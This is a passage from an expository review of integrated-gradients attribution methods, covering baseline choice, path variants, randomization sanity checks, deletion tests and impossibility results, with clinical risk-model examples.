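The calculation is right, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the method. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to divide between the features, and completeness holds. The argument that $x_1$ matters relies on a third input, (2.1, 0). If we explain that input with (0, 0) as the baseline, the method correctly assigns 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Pramanik and colleagues extend the objection to smooth networks, where the slopes along the line can be tiny instead of zero, but then the total change along the line is tiny too.

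They also report a large practical advantage for HETA, their own method for language models, which combines the flow of attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of hiding each word. They tested it on 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question. They scaled the scores to add up to 1, then subtracted the story's share from the relevant passage's share. Integrated gradients got between -0.28 and -0.41 on four models, and HETA got between 4.25 and 5.10. HETA's scores can't be negative, so under this definition its result can't exceed 1. The reported numbers must be on some other scale, which makes the size of the advantage hard to judge.

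A better example for the objection is a case where two effects cancel. Suppose a drug $d$ is dangerous above a threshold and an antidote $a$ counteracts it:

$$f(d, a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - a - 0.5)$$

A patient has had one unit of the drug and one unit of the antidote, and the baseline is a patient who has had neither. Both amounts rise together along the line, so $d - a$ stays at 0, the output is flat, and both get a score of zero. The drug alone would have raised the output to 0.5. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the two, including the one in which the drug comes first, so it gives 0.25 to the drug and -0.25 to the antidote. Integrated gradients gives the antidote -0.5 if the baseline is a patient who took only the drug, but somebody has to suspect the antidote's role to choose that baseline.

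### Why the straight line collects noise

Even with a sensible baseline, the points between it and the input may be unrealistic. The points between a black image and a photograph are dark, low-contrast copies of the photograph. Unless the training data contain such copies, they are off-distribution, and training doesn't ensure that the network handles them reasonably. Myana and colleagues add that ordinary training doesn't keep the gradients smooth. It rewards correct outputs, and a network can give nearly correct outputs even if its gradients change sharply between nearby inputs.

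One might expect the jumps to average out along the line. Completeness guarantees this for the total, but not for the individual features. Take the function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

whose last term never changes the output by more than 0.01. With a baseline of (0, 0), two nearly identical inputs get very different scores:

| Input | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
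|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 11 | -9 |
| (1, 0.99) | 1.98 | 0.46 | 1.53 |

Without the ripple, the scores for (1, 1) would be 1 and 1. Along the line to (1, 1), the ripple slopes steeply up in one feature and steeply down in the other, so it moves ten units of credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the slopes are constant along that line and a single step already gives the exact integral. This example is extreme, but the same effect on a smaller scale could produce the speckled images the method is known for.

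Saturation makes the problem worse. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots a model's output for the correct class as photographs brighten from black. The output rises early and then barely changes, so most of the credit comes from points near the baseline. In the creatinine and lactate model, the risk similarly rises from 0.047 to 0.998 for a patient with both values three standard deviations above average, with about 81 percent of the rise on the first half of the line and 5 percent on the last third. The patient's scores therefore mostly reflect how the output changes as an average patient becomes very ill, and hardly depend on how the model behaves near the patient's own values.

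That is a fair account of where the risk came from, as long as the model is reliable near the baseline. If it isn't, the points that matter most are also the least trustworthy. The flat part of the line can also distort the attributions, because individual features can receive large contributions of opposite sign that add up to almost nothing, as in the ripple example.

### Moving the features in a different order

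Researchers first tried to avoid noisy regions by changing the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the features with the smallest slopes first, so that the path avoids steep and erratic regions where it can. Blur Integrated Gradients (2020) starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. It doesn't need a separate baseline, and the images along the path look like out-of-focus photographs.

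Both have side effects. In the creatinine and lactate model, creatinine always has the smaller slope, so the simplest form of the guided path raises creatinine first and then lactate. As the earlier comparison showed, this route gives lactate more than five times as much credit as creatinine, although lactate has only twice the weight. The guided path changed the explanation even though this model had no noise to avoid. Myana and colleagues similarly object that avoiding steep slopes can discard useful information along with the noise. Blurring tends to highlight the outlines of objects, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*.

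Kim and colleagues want to introduce large shapes before fine texture, but without blurring. They treat the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix, one for each colour, and split it into simple patterns using singular value decomposition:

$$x - x' = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $\sigma_k$ measures the strength of a pattern. The strongest usually contain the overall shapes, and the weakest contain texture and noise. The path is

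$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_k \phi_k(\alpha)\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $\phi_k$ rises from 0 to 1 and starts later for weaker patterns. In their standard setting, pattern $k$ starts at $\alpha = 0.6\,(1 - \sigma_k/\sigma_1)$ and is complete 0.4 later.

They compared ten methods on three datasets and three networks. For each method, they added pixels in order of their scores and measured the network's confidence, then did the same while removing pixels. The difference between the two results is higher when the scores pick out the pixels that the network uses. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the results were:

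| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral method does much better than the straight line and takes only about 16 percent more time. It improves much less on Blur Integrated Gradients, which did better with ResNet18 on both of the other datasets. Blur Integrated Gradients also starts from a blurred image and the spectral method from a black one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. In another test, Kim and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from a set of small images and retrained the network on what was left. With half of the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, lower than for any other method.

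The spectral path method of Kim and colleagues keeps completeness, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, but it can violate symmetry. They state that it keeps all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients, but their proof of symmetry covers only rotations and reflections of the whole image, while the original axiom concerns two individual features. In one example, a two-by-two image has 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, the baseline is black, and the output is the product of the two top pixels. These two pixels have the same value and the same role, and integrated gradients gives each 0.5. The spectral path in its standard setting gives 0.28 to the left one and 0.72 to the right one, because the path depends on their positions in the image.

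The fourth pixel is black in both the baseline and the image, but along the path it brightens to about 0.41 and then darkens again. A pixel with the same colour as the baseline can therefore get credit, which partly fixes the problem of black pixels getting none. But the path is no longer monotone, so a feature can also get a negative score even when nothing between the baseline and the input lowers the output.

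For a hospital, the improvement may not matter much. A single row of laboratory values contains only one pattern, so the spectral path is the straight line and gives the same scores. Health records represented as embeddings have several patterns, but there is no reason to think the strongest are the most meaningful. In a pilot test on text, the spectral path did about as well as the straight line only when the patterns moved nearly together.

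### Keeping the line and changing the weights

Two other proposals from 2026 can keep the straight line but count some parts of it more than others. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over baselines taken from the line itself. If a baseline sits at position $s$, its scores include only the slopes from $s$ to 1. A slope at position $\alpha$ therefore counts for every baseline that comes before it. With evenly spread baselines, that is a fraction $\alpha$ of them, so the whole average reduces to one integral:

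$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This takes no more computation than integrated gradients and gives little weight to the region near the baseline. Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the noise in the slopes is independent from point to point, the variance of the scores falls to a third. They confirmed this in 1,000 trials with artificial noise added to the slopes of three simple functions, each with three inputs, but did not test a trained network.

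A lower variance helps only if the noise shrinks more than the scores do. The typical size of the noise, which is the square root of the variance, falls to 58 percent. In a linear model the scores fall to 50 percent, so they become slightly noisier relative to their size. For the first patient, with both values at 1, the scores fall to 63 percent, so they become slightly less noisy relative to their size. For the very ill patient, with both values at 3, they fall to 35 percent, because most of her risk builds up near the baseline, where the new weights are smallest. The method therefore does worst when the output saturates early, as it does for photographs.

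The scores now add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output along the line, rather than to the change from the baseline. For the first patient, the total is 0.285 instead of 0.453. The method can also violate Sensitivity. For $f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 1$, but it climbs above 1 on the way and its average is 1, so the only feature gets a score of zero.

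Myana and colleagues change the rule for dividing the credit at each step. Their method takes the whole change in output between two neighbouring points and divides it in the proportions

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At a high temperature the shares are almost equal, so a sudden spike in one slope has little effect. At a low temperature the features with the steepest slopes take nearly everything. Myana and colleagues settled on a temperature of 3 for their image classifiers.

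On six ImageNet networks, their method was about level with the best rival in tests that add or remove pixels, with an average lead of 0.44 percent. It did better at finding the object, with an overlap of 0.162 on one network, compared with 0.078 for integrated gradients. The largest gains were in stability. When they slightly disturbed the images fed to that network, the scores changed by at most 0.00009, compared with 0.69 for integrated gradients.

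Much of this stability comes from the formula. A rule that always divided the change in output equally among the pixels would be extremely stable but explain nothing, and a high temperature moves the method towards that rule. Each share is also tiny with so many pixels, which makes the method look stable on any measure of absolute change. One of the reported measures corrects for the size of the scores and still favours the method on the same network, 1.1 to 30.3, so small scores don't account for all of the gain.

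More seriously, a feature with a slope of zero still gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. Suppose we add a bed number to the creatinine and lactate model, but it has no effect on the output. At a temperature of 3, the first patient's scores are 0.155 for lactate, 0.150 for creatinine and 0.148 for the bed number. A lower temperature would separate the scores better, but the bed number's score would never be exactly zero. The right temperature also depends on the units of the features, since changing the units changes the slopes.

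Every share is positive, so the sign of a score depends only on whether the total output was rising or falling. For the earlier patient whose raised creatinine and low lactate cancel out, both scores are zero, so the method hides two effects that integrated gradients shows. The sum check is no use here either, because the shares add up to 1 at every step, which makes the total correct even with a single step.

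The guided path and all three methods from 2026 keep implementation invariance, since they use only the inputs, the outputs and the gradients. They differ on the other axioms. The guided path depends on the model, so the path for the average of two models may differ from the path for either one, which breaks linearity. The entropy-regularized shares also break linearity, because they depend on the squares of the slopes.

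| Method | Completeness | Dummy axiom | Linearity | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, according to the 2021 paper |
| Spectral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for rotations and reflections of the image |
| Path-sampled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularized | Yes | No | No | Yes |

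## Do attributions depend on what the model has learned?

The axioms describe how a method should treat any function, including one that has learned nothing. Satisfying them doesn't guarantee that someone looking at the attributions could tell a trained model from a useless one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. A saliency map shows the attribution of each pixel in an image as brightness or colour. Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without any model or training data, so a convincing map is weak evidence that a method explains the model.

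### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The weight test keeps a network's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, until none of the learned weights remain. After each step, the tester recomputes the attributions and compares them with the originals.

In the label test, researchers shuffle the labels in the training data and train a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until their predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training examples, which was possible only through memorisation. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, we could not use it to learn how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

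Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed in the weight test, however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible in its attribution map after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new pixel scores also stayed high, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

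The label test gave a similar result. When the network was trained on random labels, many attributions changed sign, but the handwritten digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these attributions for legitimate ones.

### What multiplying by the input does

Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline. Random weights change the slope, but the distance is the same for every network. For a linear model with weights $w$, the attributions are $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. (The 2018 paper's derivation has an extra factor of 1/2, which is a slip, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

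The same thing happens with laboratory values. Suppose a linear model uses four standardised values and the baseline is the average patient:

| Feature | Distance from baseline | Trained weight | Score | Random weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | -1 | -3 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | -1 | -2 | -0.8 | -1.6 |
| Lactate | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Sodium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

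If we ignore the signs of the scores, creatinine and blood pressure have the largest scores in both models, followed by lactate and then sodium. The rank correlation between the two models' scores is 0.8, although the second model's weights are meaningless. If we keep the signs, the correlation is -0.2. Lactate has the largest trained weight but a small score, because this patient's lactate is almost average.

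Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, had made much the same point a few months earlier in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to a workshop paper. The workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights gave explanations that were visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly traced the result for integrated gradients to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels whose score is zero for every network. In a typical image of a handwritten digit, nearly 80 percent of the pixels are black, so a black baseline gives them all a score of zero. Setting the same half of the entries to zero in two lists of random positive numbers is enough to give them a rank correlation above 0.8.

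Without the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. Sundararajan and Taly got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the images by two unrelated lists of random numbers, so the distance from the baseline accounts for nearly all of the remaining similarity. When the attributions kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim that these results made the attributions trustworthy, and they agreed that the pictures needed more careful design.

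The two sides therefore disagree more about what people see than about the numbers. Signed scores depend on the weights, while the size of a score depends heavily on the input. A hospital display that shows only the size of each score could show little more than how abnormal the patient's values are, and it might look sensible to a doctor even if the model were random.

### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

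Another objection is that the similarity may come from the data. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may highlight it, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. Similar maps then can't be used to judge the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network highlights. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The random network's maps highlighted both photographs, while those of the trained network, which was about 77 percent accurate, highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, passed this one.

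Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so their result doesn't show that integrated gradients would pass the test. But it weakens the case for judging any method by its result on one dataset. They add that, on a suitable task, the test may be so easy that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

Noisy maps can easily pass the randomization test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that one of the similarity measures from 2018 gives nearly the best possible result to maps made of independent random numbers. Such maps never resemble each other, so they appear to depend strongly on the weights. The test therefore favours noisy methods, including gradients and, to a lesser degree, integrated gradients.

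A good method can fail the weight randomization test. If the lower layers of a network ignore the patient's bed number, scrambling the upper layers' weights cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful method must give it a score of zero both before and after. Networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, can also produce similar outputs after that layer is randomized, and their explanations should then stay similar too. Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Guided backpropagation clearly beat integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight randomization test.

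They conclude that the weight test should not be used to rank methods. Sarpong and Commey still call both 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient. That seems right to me for a completely scrambled network, but not for one with only its upper layers scrambled.

### Text, weather and medical images

Results for images need not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with a version that leaves out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline. They scrambled the models' weights and measured how similar the new explanations were to the originals. For an image network, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the similarity. For a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the median similarity was close to zero with both versions.

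Their explanation is that a word's score is a sum over the coordinates of its embedding. These coordinates have no stable pattern like the outline of a bird in an image, and their positive and negative scores tend to cancel. The averages cover only ten inputs, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. Models that turn diagnosis codes into embeddings and add up the signed scores, as Du and colleagues do, probably resemble the text model more than the image model. A model that takes a row of raw laboratory values is closer to the image model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing attributions with and without the multiplication to see how much of the pattern comes from the input. This would be easy to do for a hospital's model.

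The most careful recent test is in *GNN-VIEW*, which explains a weather model. It scrambles all the model's weights at once and does this five times. As a control, it also compares the scrambled networks' attributions with each other, which shows how much similarity the input and the architecture produce without any learning. The scrambled networks' attributions resembled one another more than they resembled those of the trained network. This held for 50 random predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, which were chosen with a cap on how many could come from one weather variable.

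*GeoXplain* (2026) also tested a weather model, scrambling its layers from the output towards the input. The attributions from every method tested shrank to almost nothing once the scrambling reached the input layers. I count this as a modest success, because a scrambled network that barely responds to its input would produce tiny gradients whatever it had learned before.

The result can depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of networks that classify medical images, integrated gradients changed more than any other method after full scrambling. Its cosine similarity to the original scores was 0.628, where 1 means that two lists are proportional. The network's built-in explanation appeared to fail clearly by this measure, with a similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between its top tenth of image patches before and after scrambling was only 0.109, close to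 the value of about 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

Training also affects the results of these tests. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations of an image network pretrained on ImageNet lost more of their structure under scrambling than explanations of the same architecture trained from scratch. A method's result therefore depends partly on the network being tested.

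Two similar maps can also come from very different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as random walks from the output back to the input. Scrambling the weights changed the walks almost completely, but some of the maps kept part of their structure. Across images, the correlation between the change in the walks and the similarity of the maps was at most 0.19.

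### When a tiny change moves the credit

Even with a fixed, well-trained model, two nearly identical patients can get different explanations. In the earlier example with $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and a baseline of (0, 0), all the credit moved from one finding to the other between Monday and Tuesday. Raising $x_1$ from 0.999 to 1.001 would have had the same effect, although the output would have risen by only 0.001.

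The kink, where $x_1 = x_2$, passes through the baseline, so the whole line from the baseline to the input changes sides of the kink at once. The kink in $\min(x_1, x_2 + 0.5)$ does not pass through the baseline, and that function's scores change gradually. They are 1 and 0.5 at (2, 1) and about 0.995 and 0.505 at (2.01, 1), because the line crosses the kink at a single point that moves only slightly between the two inputs.

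Averaging gradients along the line from baseline to input does no smoothing when a ReLU network has no constant terms and the baseline is all zeros. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so the slopes are constant along the line and integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input, with all of its jumps. Most trained networks do have constant terms, but this case is a reason to test how stable the scores are instead of assuming that averaging has smoothed them.

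The limit that Lundstrom and colleagues prove for smooth networks depends on three quantities. Suppose the slope for feature $i$ is never larger than $M$, the gradient changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, and the feature's possible values span a range of width $R_i$. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ with the same baseline,

$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(y)| \le \left(M + \frac{R_i L}{2}\right)\lVert x - y\rVert.$$

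Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous. The first term accounts for the change in the feature's distance from the baseline, which the method multiplies by a slope of at most $M$. The second accounts for the change in the average slope. If the input moves by $d$, the point at position $\alpha$ on the line moves by $\alpha d$, so the average slope changes by at most $L d/2$.

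In the creatinine and lactate model, $M$ for lactate is 0.5 and $L$ is about 0.48. If lactate can range from three standard deviations below average to three above, the factor in front of the distance is about 1.9. Raising the first patient's lactate from 1.00 to 1.01 can therefore change lactate's score by at most 0.019, and the actual change is about 0.004.

A ReLU breaks the assumption because its slope jumps at the kink, so no finite $L$ exists. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, avoids this problem. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the scores then predicted the effect of small input changes considerably better. The replacement also changes the model, so a hospital would have to check that the predictions still hold. If the softplus bends very sharply, $L$ is finite but large, and the limit offers little protection.

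An explanation can be as stable for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one, so stability doesn't show that the explanation is right. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much the attribution scores could change when they slightly disturbed the input. For the image network, this measure was 0.289 after training and 0.318 with scrambled weights. For the language model, it was 0.330 after training and 0.281 with nearly every layer scrambled.

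People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so an auditor should not treat a reassuring explanation as proof that a model is sound.

### Scoring explanations by deleting features

Deletion and insertion tests remove or add features in order of their attribution scores. They are popular because they don't require a known correct attribution for comparison.

A deletion test has to replace the removed feature with some value, and choosing that value raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. For the 80-year-old in the first example, filling in zeros favours the explanation that uses a baseline of zeros and ranks age first. Filling in the 70-year-old's values favours the explanation that uses those values as the baseline and ranks lactate first, so neither test can show which comparison a doctor needs.

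Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that this affects real networks too. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs and repeated the deletion test with different replacements, including noise, the average colour, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably, so someone could make a favoured method look good by choosing the right replacement.

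In a linear model, the attribution method that scores best depends on how the test changes the features. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. This product is also its integrated-gradients score for a baseline of zeros, so integrated gradients is among the best methods in that test. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by half the weight on average, whatever the feature's value. The best order in which to change features then depends only on their weights, which favours the plain gradient.

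Insertion tests gave a more stable ranking across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues trust them less than deletion tests. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of filler, which is off-distribution. They measured how far each intermediate image was from normal ones in the network's internal representation, and found that the steps producing 80 percent of the insertion score use mostly off-distribution images. Methods therefore score well if they quickly make the image look normal again, which may have little to do with why the network classified the original as it did. In deletion tests, most of the score comes from early steps, when the image is still fairly normal.

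None of the usual filler images both removed the information and kept the image normal. Many led the network to predict a class with confidence, so they weren't neutral inputs. Picard and colleagues propose generating a filler image for each network that leaves its last hidden layer inactive. This improves the trade-off between these two goals but doesn't remove it.

A deletion test is more informative with controls. *GNN-VIEW* compares removing inputs in order of attribution with removing them in random order and in order of size. Integrated gradients was better than input size alone at identifying the weather variables whose removal changed the forecast most. The test never removes the target's latest value at the same place, because the network copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would score well. But the replacement values and the baseline are both long-run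 averages, so the test provides little evidence about whether that baseline was a good choice.

Another common score measures whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object in the photograph, but a network may recognise a boat by the water around it. When *Playing the Network Backward* tuned one of its methods to highlight the object, this score rose from 0.509 to 0.711, but the explanations became over four times as sensitive to small changes in the image.

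### Molecules with a known answer

These problems would be easier to solve if we knew what the network was doing. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks whose workings are known because every weight was set by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms within a molecule, so a correct attribution ranks the motif's atoms above all others. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. If an attribution method ranks another atom above a motif atom, the cause can't be a shortcut that the network has learned.

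Integrated gradients was the most successful of seven methods. When the model's output was designed to stay between 0 and 1, integrated gradients ranked all the motif atoms first in every molecule for many of the motifs. Plain gradients and gradient times input failed with this output because it is saturated at the input.

For one motif, however, integrated gradients ranked the atoms wrongly in about 15 percent of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced one of these failures through the network. The molecule has a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours, one of them outside the motif. This extra carbon got a higher score than two motif atoms, even though removing it leaves the prediction unchanged.

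The baseline sets every atom and bond to zero, so at position $\alpha$ on the line each of them is present to the degree $\alpha$. A message from one atom to another is the product of three numbers, one for each atom and one for the bond, which makes it $\alpha^3$. One unit checks whether the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours by adding their messages and subtracting 3:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

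The unit is off until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. After that, slightly increasing the extra carbon's value increases the unit's output, and when $\alpha$ is large enough, this affects the prediction through the later layers. Nearly all of the extra carbon's attribution comes from $\alpha$ values of about 0.96 and above.

The network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. One of them detects the motif when the fourth carbon is fully present or fully absent, but the prediction can drop to 0 when that carbon is partly present. The function therefore does depend on the fourth carbon, as the integrated gradients attributions indicate, but only at inputs that no molecule could produce. This misleads a chemist who wants to know which atoms matter in real molecules. Models that use embeddings of medical records could have the same problem, because a patient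 cannot have a fraction of a diagnosis.

A second motif had a similar fault in only two molecules. To make the problem worse deliberately, Matuszek and colleagues built two networks for the same motif that give identical predictions for real molecules, but one performs redundant calculations with neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for the simpler network and spread attribution across the molecule for the other. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the networks' outputs differ when atoms are only partly present.

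No one knows how often trained networks behave like this, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their collection to rank attribution methods. Their networks are unusual, and the motifs contain no rings, which rules out many common chemical structures. Their main score also measures only the order of the atoms, so even when the order is perfect, a chemist who didn't already know the motif would have to guess where in the list the important atoms end.

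## Do attributions show what would happen if a feature changed?

Suppose a model has a single feature and outputs $f(x) = 4x(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 1 at $x = 0.5$, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.8$ the output is 0.64 and the slope is -2.4, so raising $x$ slightly lowers the output. With only one feature, completeness makes its attribution equal to the whole change in output from the baseline:

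| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution at $x = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | -0.36 |

The slope at 0.8 is the same in every row, but the attribution can be positive, zero or negative. Someone who saw +0.64 and lowered $x$ to 0.7 to reduce the output would instead raise the output to 0.84.

In a clinical risk model, a positive score for a laboratory value does not mean that lowering the value would lower the risk. Sarpong and Commey's list of errors in published papers includes this kind of misreading, which treats an attribution as the effect of raising a feature.

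Part of the problem is easy to fix. Both low and high potassium are dangerous, so suppose a risk score equals $(k - 4)^2$, where $k$ is the potassium level. Against a baseline of 4, a patient with a potassium of 3 gets an attribution of +1, but lowering her potassium to 2.5 would raise the score from 1 to 2.25. A doctor who knows the baseline can divide the attribution by the difference between her level and the baseline, $3 - 4 = -1$. The result is the average slope between the two levels, also -1, which correctly suggests that her risk falls as her potassium rises.

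For $f$ with a baseline of 0, dividing by the distance still gives the wrong sign at 0.8. The average slope between 0 and 0.8 is +0.8, but the slope at 0.8 is -2.4. The average slope of a quadratic function between two points equals its slope at their midpoint, and here the midpoint, 0.4, is on the other side of the peak from 0.8. A clinical model could learn a hump like this if patients with the highest values of some test got the most aggressive treatment and so died less often than patients with moderately high values.

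### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this problem for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They treat reading an attribution like a diagnostic test. A reader might ask, for example, whether the model's output would rise if this patient's lactate rose slightly. The reader answers yes or no from the attributions alone, and may decide partly by chance.

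We can judge a way of reading attributions by two numbers. The true-positive rate is the probability of answering yes when the output does rise, for whichever such model gives the lowest probability. The true-negative rate is the probability of answering no when the output does not rise, again in the worst case. A coin that says yes 70 percent of the time has a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a true-negative rate of 0.3, and any other coin also has rates that add up to 1. According to the theorem, no way of reading the attributions can beat a coin:

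$$\text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} \le 1.$$

The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, roughly one in which a model's output can bend a few times as a feature changes. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie outside the small region around the patient that the question is about. If the method averages over many baselines, some must lie outside that region.

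The proof needs only two models that get the same attribution but have different correct answers. Here are three models at $x = 0.8$, with a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0.8 | Attribution | Output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8x$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| $\min(1.28x,\ 0.64)$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| $4x(1-x)$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Someone who sees only a prediction of 0.64 and an attribution of 0.64 can't tell these models apart, so they must answer yes with the same probability $q$ for all of them. The output of $0.8x$ rises, so the true-positive rate is at most $q$. The output of $4x(1-x)$ falls, so the true-negative rate is at most $1-q$, and the sum of the two rates can't exceed 1.

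The same construction works with many features. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution is the change in its function between the baseline and the patient. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that this is the only score that completeness and the dummy axiom allow for a function of one feature. We can give lactate's function any slope near the patient's value and bend it further away to keep the total change from the baseline the same. The patient's prediction and all the attributions stay the same, but the model responds differently to a small change in lactate.

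The dummy axiom is necessary here. Without it, a method for two features could report the slope of the first feature as its score and give the second feature the remainder of the total. This method would satisfy completeness and linearity, but it would often give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the dummy axiom, so they cannot assign scores this way.

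### Why a distant baseline hides the slope

Completeness ties the scores to the model's outputs at two points, the baseline and the input. If those points are far apart, a change in the model near the patient can be offset by a change elsewhere on the line between them, but a closer baseline leaves little room for this. With a baseline of 0.79 in the quadratic example, the attribution is -0.0236 and the average slope is -2.36, nearly the true slope of -2.4. However, the explanation then compares the patient with someone almost identical to her, which doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why her risk is higher than average.

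How close is close enough depends on how sharply the model bends. With $L$ again standing for the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, every feature satisfies

$$\left|\text{average slope} - \text{slope at the input}\right| \le \frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert}{2}.$$

In the quadratic example, $L$ is 8. With a baseline of 0, the limit is 3.2, which is exactly the gap between the average slope of +0.8 and the slope at the input of -2.4. With a baseline of 0.7, the limit is 0.4 and the average slope is -2, so the slope at the input must be between -2.4 and -1.6, and is therefore certain to be negative. But computing an attribution doesn't give the value of $L$, which may be very large for a large neural network.

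Another option is a baseline closer to each patient. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) suggests using the patient's own counterfactual, which is roughly what her record would look like without the disease. Features that the disease has not changed would then have the same value in both records and get a score of zero. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, the upper bound on the error in the scores is lower when the baseline is closer to the ideal counterfactual. This is a sensible way to choose a comparison, but the error here is the difference from the scores that the ideal counterfactual would give. A very ill patient is still far from her healthy counterpart, so even those ideal scores could give the wrong direction for the effect of a small change in lactate.

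### How often does the sign mislead?

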